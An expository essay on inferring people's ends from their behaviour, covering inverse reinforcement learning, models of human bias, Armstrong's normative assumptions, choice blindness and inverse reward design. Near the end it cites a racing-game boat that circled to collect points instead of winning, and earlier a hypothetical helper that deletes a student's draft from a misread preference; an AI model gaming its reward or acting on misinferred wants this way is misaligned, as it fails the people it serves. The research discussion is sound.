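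Alice wants to eat at a vegetarian café, and the shortest route passes a doughnut shop. In the model, each place gives her one reward on arrival and another a step later. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that doughnuts are worth 12 and then −5, that the café is worth 12 and then 14, and that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its full value. At the start, the shop is three steps away and the café five:

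$$\text{shop: } \frac{12}{4} - \frac{5}{5} = 2 \qquad \text{café: } \frac{12}{6} + \frac{14}{7} = 4$$

She heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the shop, the café is still two steps away:

$$\text{shop: } 12 - \frac{5}{2} = 9.5 \qquad \text{café: } \frac{12}{3} + \frac{14}{4} = 7.5$$

Alice goes into the shop and eats doughnuts. She is naïve, because she didn't foresee that she would. Beth has the same wants but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

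The observer sees only the walks and has to work backwards. Write $\theta$ for a full description of a person, made up of what she wants, what she believes, how steeply she discounts, whether she is naïve or sophisticated, and how noisily she chooses. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\theta \mid \text{walks}) \propto P(\text{walks} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta)$$

Evans and colleagues made every value within a fixed range equally likely at the start. The model infers from Alice's walk that she either chooses very noisily or is naïve. If she is naïve, she must like the café better than the shop, enough to set off for it but not enough to walk past the doughnuts. In another scenario, a person eats doughnuts on two trips out of three, and the model still gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the trip to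 the café as noise.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences by asking people to make the same judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three trips, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the café. That is close to the model's 0.59, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so people may have been evenly split. The other two experiments are better evidence. When 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had seen her choose the café before, they rated temptation as the best explanation of both Alice's walk and Beth's. When 71 others wrote their own explanations without this background, the three most common kinds were also the three that the model scored highest. These results show that the model's inferences are much like people's, but not that either are right about what anyone wants, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

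The doughnut shop has another branch, closer to where Alice starts. Evans and colleagues first assumed that she likes the two branches equally, so temptation explained why she ended up at the farther one. In a later analysis, they allowed her to prefer the farther branch, or not to know that the nearer one was open. Both explanations scored higher than temptation, which fits the walk only if her liking for the café falls within a narrow range. Whether the walk is evidence of weakness or of an arbitrary taste for one branch therefore depends on whether the observer allows for such a taste.

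Further evidence could separate these explanations. If Alice learns that the nearer branch is open and still walks to the farther one, ignorance becomes less likely. If she picks the same branch when both are equally close, temptation becomes less likely. Neither test would help if her impatience were part of what she wants, because the model assigns all discounting to the planner.

### When the list is too short

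An observer whose list of possible mistakes omits the real one may get further from the truth as data accumulate. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. They gave her choices to a model in which people choose optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, the model assigned a very high probability to the hypothesis that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally wrote it, the model treated the whole episode as noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it started. A second model, which allowed for hyperbolic discounting, never assigned a high probability to the hypothesis that she didn't care about finishing.

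Both models could be wrong if she has an unusual end. Perhaps she enjoys writing against a deadline and waits on purpose. An observer might offer her a binding deadline a week earlier and change nothing else. Someone who waits for the rush has little reason to object, since the earlier deadline provides it too, but someone who wants the free days beforehand has a reason to object. A sophisticated procrastinator might welcome the offer, and a naïve one would see no need for it. Her response is therefore some evidence of why she waits, but it can't settle the question.

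Steinhardt and Evans also point out that a serious mistake about ends can have little effect on predictions. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work will be right 99 per cent of the time. A model that has the right goal could easily do worse if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it.

Recent work has made the list longer. Cognitive scientists use the term *inverse planning* for working back from actions to the mental states behind them, and *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a formula for inferring a person's goal and beliefs together. For a single action $a$, goal $g$ and belief $b$, it amounts to

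$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\, P(b)\, P(a \mid b, g)$$

An observer who sees the man put salt in his coffee might think that 60 per cent of people want sugar in coffee and 0.1 per cent want salt. The observer might also think that 5 per cent would mistake this jar for sugar, while 90 per cent would recognise it as salt. Wanting sugar and misreading the jar then scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, and wanting salt and reading the jar correctly scores 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so a mistake is about 33 times as likely. If the observer has to treat the two wants as equally common, the odds become 18 to 1 that he wanted salt. As in the clinic example, the conclusion depends on how common each want is.

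Inferring ends also requires a list of possible ends, which *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) gets from a language model. In one test, Carol has to book a restaurant for a colleague's surprise birthday party without knowing the colleague's tastes. The language model proposes 20 hypotheses about those tastes, and the system calculates how likely the colleague's past meals would be under each. She had chosen Thai food only once, but the system correctly favoured the hypotheses in which she likes it, because circumstances explained her other meals. However, a language model is likely to propose common tastes, and the system can't infer a taste that isn't among the 20 hypotheses, no matter how many meals it observes.

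People sometimes act as they do because of their relationship, not because of an odd end or an error. If two friends at a restaurant share their dishes, a standard model concludes that each wanted to eat several dishes, even if neither cares about variety. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) adds the relationship to the model, as something that affects what people do together in the way that walls affect where they can walk.

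### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody knows all the ways people make mistakes, so any list of them will be incomplete. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from behaviour instead. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who blamed the missed deadline on impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A helper acting on this conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

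Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough by itself, because someone who always does the worst thing for the opposite reward also plans consistently. They therefore tried two further assumptions:

- *Known rewards*: the observer knows what the person wants in some tasks. A neural network learns the planner from those tasks. The observer then holds the planner fixed and looks for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in the other tasks.
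- *Near-optimality*: the person is close to optimal. The network first learns to imitate perfect planners. The observer then adjusts the planner and the rewards together until they fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used simulated people on 14-by-14 grids, with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some people planned perfectly. Others discounted hyperbolically, looked only a few steps ahead, or were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would work. With and without added noise, there were 12 kinds of people. Each method's score was the reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the rewards the method had inferred, as a share of the greatest possible reward. Shah and colleagues also measured how often each method predicted a person's next move after the walls had changed. The table gives averages over the 12 kinds.

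| Method | Share of possible reward | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% | 59% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 80% | 59% |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 90% | 60% |
| Learn the planner, starting near optimal | 86% | 61% |
| Learn the planner with neither assumption | 3% | 69% |

The last method predicted people's behaviour best but failed to find out what they wanted. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Shah said that a score near zero is what one would expect from pursuing a random reward function. The inferred rewards were meaningless on their own, although they produced the right behaviour when combined with the planner.

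Shah and colleagues were cautious about the two methods that worked. All five methods in the table used a neural network as the planner, which only approximates real planning. With an exact planning algorithm instead, they recovered 98 per cent of the possible reward from people who planned perfectly, compared with 87 per cent for the method with known rewards. They concluded that the network's inaccuracy lost more reward than learning the biases gained. That is true for people whom the exact algorithm suited, but averaged over all 12 kinds of people, the algorithm recovered only 72 per cent, because it did very badly with some of the noisy ones. All the people were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show that real people's biases are regular enough to learn.

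The ends in this experiment were entirely arbitrary, since one square was better than another only because the simulated person wanted to be there. The first two learning methods still found most of what these people wanted. The methods had to assume something about how well people plan or about what they want in some other task, but not that their ends were sensible.

An odd end can still mislead the observer if the person pursues it everywhere. Suppose the woman at the office loves climbing stairs, but the observer labels several of her tasks as if her only aim were to arrive quickly. The network will learn that she has a bias towards stairs, and the observer will correct for this bias in every later task. More tasks with the same wrong label would strengthen the error. Seeing her climb the stairs on a day off, when she has nowhere to be, would help more.

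Shah and Filan discussed a similar case. Shah said that a machine watching someone eat cake shouldn't conclude that they don't care about their health, since people give in to short-term temptations. Filan replied that a person can care about living a long time and also think that cake is sometimes worth it. Shah agreed, but warned against treating every choice as optimal. If a machine did that and also saw this person put on a seat belt, it might conclude that they mind dying in a car crash but don't mind dying from the health effects of cake.

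### Doing better than the person

Shah and colleagues could see that the best predictor had failed because they knew the true rewards in their experiment. An observer of real people cannot check this. Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that the problem would remain even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use that table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

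Christiano argues that a more accurate model of a human expert improves imitation, but a machine meant to outperform the expert needs information about which parts of the expert's behaviour to disregard. A model of human error supplies this information, so Christiano calls it "the main affair". Predictive accuracy doesn't show which error model to choose because, as with the umbrella, models that differ about the errors can predict the same behaviour.

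The table already includes the results of every test an observer could run by showing the person something. It lists what the man at the clinic would do after seeing the calendar, after meeting the anaesthetist, and after hearing any argument anyone could put to him. So the observer would know exactly which information would change his choice, but would still have to decide which changes were corrections. A man who switches to Wednesday may have noticed his mistake, or he may have an odd end and be embarrassed to admit it. The table would also include his answers to further questions about this, but the observer would have to decide how much to trust them.

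Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Psychology might eventually provide a better model, but Christiano thinks it more likely to show that the question of what the human brain is optimising wasn't well defined. The most principled answer may be something like reproductive success, which is not what someone hoping to help people is looking for.

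### What economists count as a mistake

Economists face the same problem when they judge whether a policy makes people better off. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), Kőszegi and Rabin say the traditional method infers well-being from choices by assuming that people are 100 per cent rational. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), they consider people who do things they wouldn't do if they could fully assess the consequences. They argue that choices can reveal both a person's preferences and her mistakes, but only with additional assumptions.

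Suppose a gambler bets on red whenever black has come up five times in a row, and accepts worse odds than usual to do so. An observer who assumes that she cares only about money can infer that she thinks red is due, and can then use this false belief to interpret her other bets, for example to work out how much risk she is willing to take. But she might make the same bets because she likes to back whichever colour has been losing, as some people like to support the weaker team. Her bets are evidence of a mistake only if the assumption about money is right. Showing her a record of past spins might separate the two explanations, because once she learns that red is no more likely after five blacks, she has no reason to keep accepting worse odds unless she enjoys the bet.

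Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid needing a theory of mistakes. Bernheim explains that their framework defines welfare directly in terms of choice, rather than well-being or the goals behind the choice. Roughly, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, the rule doesn't rank them.

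Under this rule, odd ends count like any others. If the man at the clinic picks the painful operation on Tuesday every time, then Tuesday is better for him, and nobody has to decide whether his indifference makes sense. But consistent errors count too. A woman who always takes the stairs because she wrongly thinks the lift is slow is, by this standard, better off on the stairs. If she takes the lift one morning in ten, the rule doesn't rank the two. More data can only remove rankings, because each new choice may contradict an old one. Bernheim and Rangel allow for refinements, so an economist could discard the choices she made before learning the lift's true speed. But deciding which choices to discard requires a view about what counts as a mistake, which the framework was meant to avoid.

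In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people decide for themselves which of their choices were mistakes. Participants first reported which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, with a financial incentive to answer carefully. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many changed the choice to fit the rule. This is good evidence that those choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards, although some people may have changed their answers because they thought they were supposed to. The method can't detect a mistake that breaks none of the rules, and a consistent but false belief about a lift may break none of them.

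### How accurate the model has to be

Even if no model of human error is perfect, an approximate one might be good enough. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the model an observer with unlimited data can tolerate. An observer who assumes that people choose perfectly can tolerate none. Noisy rationality is a safer assumption. The observer will still learn what would be best for a person who sometimes takes every action and, in each situation, takes the best one most often. The person's mistakes can otherwise follow any pattern. The guarantee fails for the people who most need help, those whose most common choice is a mistake, such as someone who takes the lift most mornings but would be better off taking the stairs.

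It also fails if the observer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what her actions lead to. *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), a summary of this work, calls the result about discounting somewhat surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor fairly arbitrarily. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that even a tiny error in the discount factor can leave the inferred reward function almost unrelated to the true one, though they had at first expected a small error to do little harm. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. However small the error, the distance between the true and inferred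 reward functions can be 0.5 or nearly so.

For the man who walks to the bakery, a bonus for stepping onto the bridge and a penalty for leaving it can be very large and still cancel. Suppose his discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89 and infers a bonus of 4,450, a penalty of 5,000, and a reward of about 3.7 for bread. These rewards fit his behaviour because the penalty, discounted at 0.89, equals the bonus. A helper that plans with the correct factor will discount the penalty to 4,500, conclude that crossing the bridge has a net value of −50 for him, and send him by the lane instead.

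Small errors in estimating behaviour can be just as damaging on this scale. If a woman takes the stairs 50.1 per cent of the time and the observer estimates 49.9 per cent, the observer gets her preference backwards, and the distance is 1. This hardly matters unless she has a strong preference but chooses so erratically that she takes the stairs only 50.1 per cent of the time.

These are worst cases, and nobody would seriously believe that a man gets a thousand times as much from a bridge as from his bread. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such reward functions in advance might restore some of the guarantees, provided that the person's true reward function isn't among those ruled out. A presumption against strange ends could therefore also protect against errors in the model of how people choose. However, the observer would misread people who do have strange ends, attributing more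 ordinary ones to them. Treating strange ends as unlikely instead of impossible would reduce this problem, but it would also weaken the guarantee. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expects that models of behaviour will contain errors even when they are learned, because a complete account of how wants lead to actions would answer many of the main questions in psychology.

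### Limiting the size of mistakes

An observer might do without a model of people's mistakes by assuming only that the mistakes aren't too serious. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) considers several people who all want the same thing and pursue it imperfectly. The observer assumes a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible, and keeps every reward function under which everyone is within their limit. Adding a person never enlarges this set, and is sure to shrink it if they do enough things that nobody did before and their limit is low enough. If the people vary enough, the observer can in principle learn what would be best even though none of them does it.

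The method doesn't assume that people make particular mistakes or have sensible ends, but it does require them to have the same ends. Suppose one woman takes the stairs 90 per cent of the time and a colleague takes the lift 90 per cent of the time, each because of an arbitrary taste. The observer scales the two rewards so that they add up to 1, and assumes that neither person loses more than 0.09 on average by choosing badly. If the lift were better by some amount $x$, the first woman would lose $0.9x$ on average, so $x$ can be at most 0.1. By the same reasoning, the colleague's choices imply that the stairs can be better by at most 0.1. The observer wrongly concludes that stairs and lift are worth nearly the same to both of them. Watching the same two people for longer wouldn't correct this. The observer could infer a separate reward function for each person, but then neither person's choices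 would help to explain the other's.

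## Alice at the poker table: evidence from what people say and how they think

An observer who only watches what people do ignores much of the evidence about what they want. People also talk about what they want, regret some choices, and reach decisions by processes that an observer might one day be able to inspect. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand that shows why this extra evidence could help.

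Alice and Bob are playing Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. The shared cards are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, which gives her three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. If his cards were random, the chance of that would be 1 in 990, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice can call (match his bet and compare hands) or fold (give up the hand).

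Alice calls. She may want the money and think she has the better cards. Or she may want Bob, infer from his confidence that he has the tens, and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand.

| | She expects to win | She expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Calls | Folds |
| She wants Bob to win | Folds | Calls |

Her call rules out two of the four combinations of want and belief, but each want and each belief is still possible. Both remaining explanations of Alice are ordinary, unlike the degenerate explanations of the woman with the umbrella. Asking her may not help. *Poker example*, an earlier version of the puzzle, which it credits to Xavier O'Rourke, points out that people have strong motives to lie about both romance and poker.

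### Inside Alice's head

Suppose the observer can read the procedure that Alice uses to decide. Armstrong and Mindermann write out two short ones. In the first, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* one half:

$$\text{call if } P_{\text{win}}(\text{cards}) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{call if } P_{\text{win}}(\text{Bob's behaviour}) < 0.5$$

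If the cards give Alice a 99.9 per cent chance of winning and Bob's behaviour suggests only 20 per cent, she calls under both procedures, although someone trying to win would use the first and someone trying to lose would use the second. We can infer her belief from the estimate and her goal from the direction of the inequality. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to an observer who sees only her policy and not the procedure behind it.

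The inference depends on the label $P_{\text{win}}$ being right. The observer knows only that a number in the second procedure falls when Bob looks confident. If Alice thinks Bob is a habitual bluffer, his confidence is good news for her, and the number might be her chance of *losing*. She would then be following the same procedure but calling because she is unlikely to lose, so she would want the money after all.

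*Figuring out what Alice wants, part II* discusses what could justify choosing one name for the number over another. Suppose Alice sees Bob's cards after each hand, and raises the number for a kind of behaviour whenever she finds that he had weak cards when he behaved that way. Then the number seems to track her chance of winning. The case for that reading would be stronger if the number also rose when her own cards were better.

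A harder case comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to another. Bob says "aquatic" to point Alice to "dolphin", but she picks "New York" because it is on the coast. Her idea of how Bob connects words is wrong and gets worse every round, so it almost looks as if she is trying to lose. But if that idea is part of a broader understanding of Bob that she uses whenever she thinks about him, and most of that understanding is accurate, it is more reasonable to say that she is trying to understand him and failing.

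### Assuming that regret is accurate

An observer needs a normative assumption to label one part of a person's thinking as a preference and another as an error. The observer uses it to choose between explanations that predict exactly the same behaviour, so no observation of behaviour can support it. Armstrong's first example in *Normative assumptions* is that feelings and expressions of regret are accurate.

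Suppose a woman has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. Let $\alpha$ be how much more she wants the sword than the phone. Let $\beta$ be how much she likes saying that she is happy, whatever she has received, and let $\gamma$ and $\delta$ be what the sword and the phone add to that liking. If she is perfectly rational, her behaviour shows that

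$$\beta + \gamma \;\geq\; 0 \;\geq\; \beta + \delta$$

Since she didn't choose the gift, $\alpha$ does not appear. She might prefer the phone and enjoy saying the opposite. If we assume her regret is accurate, we get the missing condition, $\alpha \geq 0$.

Even this doesn't show that she is rational. She might want the sword, want to lie about it, and be so bad at lying that she tells the truth every time. The observer could let her influence which gift she gets. If she repeatedly tries to get the sword and is pleased when she does, the simplest explanation is that she is competent both at saying what she wants and at pursuing it. Simplicity alone couldn't settle the matter, but it helps once the observer has assumed something about what her words mean.

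Armstrong treats normative assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants, not a way of finding it out. A mentalist would object that Alice either wants the money or doesn't, so an assumption about regret can be wrong about her. But even on that view, an observer can't check the assumption against behaviour.

The assumption clearly fails in some cases. Someone who thanks a formal elderly relative for a present is performing, so her lack of regret means little. A gambler may regret a sensible bet merely because it lost. An advertiser can make people regret keeping an old car they were content with. A reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that someone might have a disorder that makes them regret every choice, in which case their regret would carry no information. People can also make mistakes without regretting them. The woman who takes the stairs because she wrongly believes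 the lift is slow won't feel regret until somebody tells her.

Regret also comes after a choice, so relying on it favours a person's later wants over her earlier ones. If Parfit's man regrets on Tuesday the agony he arranged on Monday, the assumption implies that his indifference on Monday was a mistake. That may be right, but it follows from the timing of his regret, and on Monday he could fairly object that this ignores what he wants then.

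### Why anchoring is a bias and an insult isn't

Almost everyone calls it a bias when people's social security numbers affect what they will pay for goods, an effect known as anchoring. One reason is that a buyer who learns that a random number raised her offer will probably regret letting it influence her.

Armstrong looks for a fuller explanation in a sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, which compares three sellers. One mentions a random number, another insults or compliments the buyer, and the third does the same as the second while broadcasting the exchange to the world. If the buyer's offer shifts in the same way each time, Armstrong would call the first shift a bias, the third perfectly rational, and the second something in between. On this view, rationality is mostly logic plus a theory of which differences between situations don't matter. Revealed preference needed the same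 kind of theory to make sense of Erna and the last apple.

Armstrong traces the theory to the stories people tell about themselves, in which they have a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy, rather than many simple ones. An insult engages one of these emotions, but a random number doesn't. People also tend to dismiss a small, isolated preference as a quirk or compulsion that they could lose without changing who they are, so they would probably dismiss an arbitrary end such as wanting pistachio only on prime-numbered dates.

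A reader suggested that someone might enjoy anchoring on numbers and pay extra to do it, just as others pay for products they enjoy. She has a bias according to the usual stories, but not if the test is regret, because she is happy with what she paid. Armstrong accepts that people's stories conflict, and that different people and cultures would resolve the conflicts very differently.

### Building a utility function from partial preferences

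Armstrong later developed these ideas into a research agenda for constructing one person's utility function. A machine would do most of the inferring, but people would have to build in the right assumptions (Future of Life Institute, 2019). The main assumption is that preferences exist inside mental models. According to *Figuring out what Alice wants*, people imagine situations and label some outcomes as better than others. Armstrong calls such a comparison a partial preference when it varies one thing and holds everything else fixed, as in "I wish I were rich rather than poor".

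The machine would collect partial preferences by asking hypothetical questions, kept short to avoid creating new wants. It would group similar answers, extend them to situations the person hasn't considered, weight them by strength and add them up. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these would change the weights. Suppose a smoker gives cigarettes a weight of 5 and the health he loses by smoking a weight of 4, so the total favours smoking. If his wish not to want cigarettes halves the first weight to 2.5, the total favours giving up. But somebody has to decide that the wish halves the weight rather than reducing it to 4.5, which would still favour smoking. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic reply, describes the process as working down from the most general preferences about preferences and updating the procedure after each level.

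The agenda tries to separate ends from mistaken means. If someone wants to date a particular person only because he thinks it would make him happy and respected, the machine should treat happiness and respect as his ends, and steer him away from the relationship if it wouldn't bring them. The machine would not correct strange or even wicked ends, because the agenda aims at what a person wants now, not what an idealised version of him would want.

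A customer's preference for pistachio over vanilla is therefore as good as any other, even if she has no reason for it. But when the machine groups and extends her answers, a method that smooths out irregularities could turn "pistachio on prime-numbered dates" into a mild liking for both flavours. Armstrong is reluctant to discard any partial preference and would keep even an unwelcome one at a very low weight, which protects odd ends a little.

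A deeper difficulty, raised by one reader, is that when Alice thinks about what Bob wants, her brain contains a model that labels some outcomes as better *for Bob*. An observer who mistook those labels for Alice's own preferences would get her ends badly wrong. The observer needs a rule for telling which models and labels represent her preferences, and cognitive science doesn't yet provide one. Armstrong thinks neuroscience can help identify people's models, but concedes that this use is still mostly science fiction.

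### Reasons people make up

For now, the practical way to learn about someone's mental models is to ask. Asking a customer which flavour she wants is fairly safe, but asking her why is riskier, because she may have no reason and make one up. If she invents the reason that she likes pistachio for its creaminess, the observer will mistake a terminal preference for an instrumental one and offer her a creamier vanilla.

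Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* that people will give reasons even for choices they didn't make. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 of these trials, or 13 per cent. Counting everything they said later, they noticed it in at most 26 per cent.

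Their explanations for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they had really chosen. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, so these can't have been the reasons for the choice. Others described the face they had originally picked, which suggests that some memory of the real choice survived. Hall, Johansson and colleagues call this effect choice blindness. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), they present it as a way to continue the work of Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose 1977 article questioned people's reports about their own minds.

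Participants may have noticed more than they admitted. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a version on a computer with colour photographs and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. The 41 participants pointed out 56.4 per cent of the swaps at the time. After the experimenters explained the trick, participants identified many of the others, which brought the total to 92.1 per cent. Their pupils also widened at swaps they hadn't mentioned. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said afterwards that they had thought the wrong pictures were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for choosing them.

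This doesn't show that most people in the original study noticed. A card trick is more convincing than a wrong picture on a screen, and Grassi and colleagues gave people five seconds to look before they had to speak. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society that interviews had ruled out participants being afraid to say something odd was going on. When Grassi and colleagues showed black-and-white faces to 23 other people, they failed to report 26 per cent of the swaps either at the time or afterwards, compared with 7 per cent for the colour photographs. But memory for the faces was poor in general, since people later identified only about half of the swaps they had pointed out themselves.

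Both studies are evidence against relying on stated reasons. Many participants responded to a request for reasons by giving ones that had nothing to do with their choices, whether they were fooled or just being cooperative. The second study gives more support for relying on stated choices, because most people seem to have known which picture they had picked. An observer interested in arbitrary ends should therefore ask what people want, and test any reason they give by changing the facts it depends on. For example, if the customer turns down the creamier vanilla, creaminess probably wasn't the reason for the original choice.

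Asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) notes earlier findings that people given an option they had rejected may come to like it more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgements of their own values depend even on the order of the questions.

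### Wanting without liking

Even someone who reports her feelings accurately may pursue things she doesn't enjoy. The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since the 1990s that different brain systems produce pursuit and enjoyment. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they describe rats that had lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive the pursuit of rewards. The rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. People with Parkinson's disease, who are also short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about rewards. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more without seeming to enjoy it more.

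Robinson and Berridge put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean the pull that a cue exerts, such as the sight of a syringe. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes this from ordinary wanting, which is a desire for a definite goal. The pull can even be unconscious. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said both buttons gave a placebo and insisted they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Their behaviour revealed a pull towards cocaine that their reports left out, though it is doubtful whether cocaine was one of their ends.

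The object of this "wanting" can be arbitrary. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, used light to stimulate part of the amygdala whenever a rat encountered a particular thing. Depending on what they paired with the stimulation, rats pursued only sugar, or only cocaine, or kept returning to a rod that shocked them painfully. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, found that stimulating one type of neuron there was enough, and that the rats would overcome a barrier to reach the rod. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning would conclude that the shocks were rewarding.

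Edmund Rolls disputes the distinction between "wanting" and liking. In his theory, set out in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a single specification of a goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and how it feels on getting it, so the two only appear to be separate. Rolls's point about economy is reasonable, but his theory is hard to reconcile with rats that seek out painful shocks. The dispute seldom matters in everyday life, because *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* notes that wanting and liking should generally rise and fall together, with addiction the most prominent exception.

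When liking and cue-driven "wanting" differ, an observer should usually give more weight to liking, because a cue can attach "wanting" to almost anything, including things the person sincerely wishes to give up. But liking isn't the same as a terminal preference either. A man who leaves money to his grandchildren won't be there to enjoy the result, and a pilgrim may hate every mile and still want to have made the journey. They want these ends in the ordinary sense, and the best evidence of such a want is that it lasts when the cue is gone and the person knows what getting the thing will feel like. Treating the cue's pull as part of the planner and the lasting want as part of the reward is another normative assumption. It seems a good one, though an observer who relied on it would misread someone who valued sudden cravings for their own sake.

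### What people's agreement shows

Although all these methods are fallible, people often agree about one another's ends. They can usually tell when somebody is angry, and they know that drink impairs judgement. Most would also expect to learn what Alice wanted from how she responds when Bob flirts with her, or from what she tells her closest friends. Letting Alice see Bob's cards would be especially revealing, because observers would then know what she believes about the hands. If she knew she had the better hand, calling would suggest that she wanted the money, and folding would suggest that she wanted Bob.

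Armstrong replies in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that these tests work only because people already assume a great deal about how humans behave. The theorem allows an Alice who wants Bob but acts exactly as a money-lover would in every situation. People dismiss this possibility because she doesn't resemble any human they know. An observer without such assumptions could badly misread our preferences. In a discussion of *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*, one participant imagined aliens who see profitable trades available to us, notice that we don't make them, and conclude that we don't want to be rich.

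Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann take people's agreement as a sign that they share normative assumptions. This makes Armstrong fairly optimistic, because a machine could extract the assumptions people already use instead of working out the right ones from first principles, much as Lewis's principles of humanity draw on what people are generally like. A reader objected that these shared assumptions are no easier to identify than preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but didn't think either task was hopeless. He saw an advantage in starting with the assumptions, because they would help a machine infer anyone's preferences, while learning what Alice wants tells it little about Bob.

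Another reader suggested that people understand others by simulating them with their own minds. If so, people should agree about what someone wants, and they will often be right, because most people want mostly the same things. But their agreement is weakest as evidence when the person's ends are unusual. Ten customers who watch a man put salt in his coffee will all say that he mistook it for sugar. If he likes it that way, they are all wrong for the same reason, and asking more people wouldn't correct the error.

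## Inverse reward design: a robot that meets lava its designer forgot

An engineer who builds a robot usually writes a reward function for it to maximise, rather than leaving it to infer her ends from her behaviour. The reward function is evidence of her ends, but it can mislead, because people often write reward functions that lead to behaviour they didn't want. In one racing game, a boat rewarded for collecting points circled on the spot to collect more of them instead of trying to win.

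*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what its designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's main example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to avoid grass where it can. She expects the robot to encounter only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward function with those two terrains in mind. This function is a *proxy* for her true one. If the robot then encounters lava and takes the proxy literally, it may well drive straight in.

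Inverse reward design (IRD) lets the robot consider where the designer tested her proxy. The test environment had no lava, so a reward function with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there as her proxy. The robot can conclude that she might have meant to include that penalty.

### Reading a proxy in its setting

IRD assumes that the designer is noisily rational when she chooses a proxy, much as inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are noisily rational when they choose actions. Each path the robot could take has a list of features $\phi$, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and the reward for the path is a weighted sum of them. If the designer's true weights are $w^*$, the probability that she writes the proxy weights $\tilde w$ for the training environment $\tilde M$ is

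$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^{*} \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

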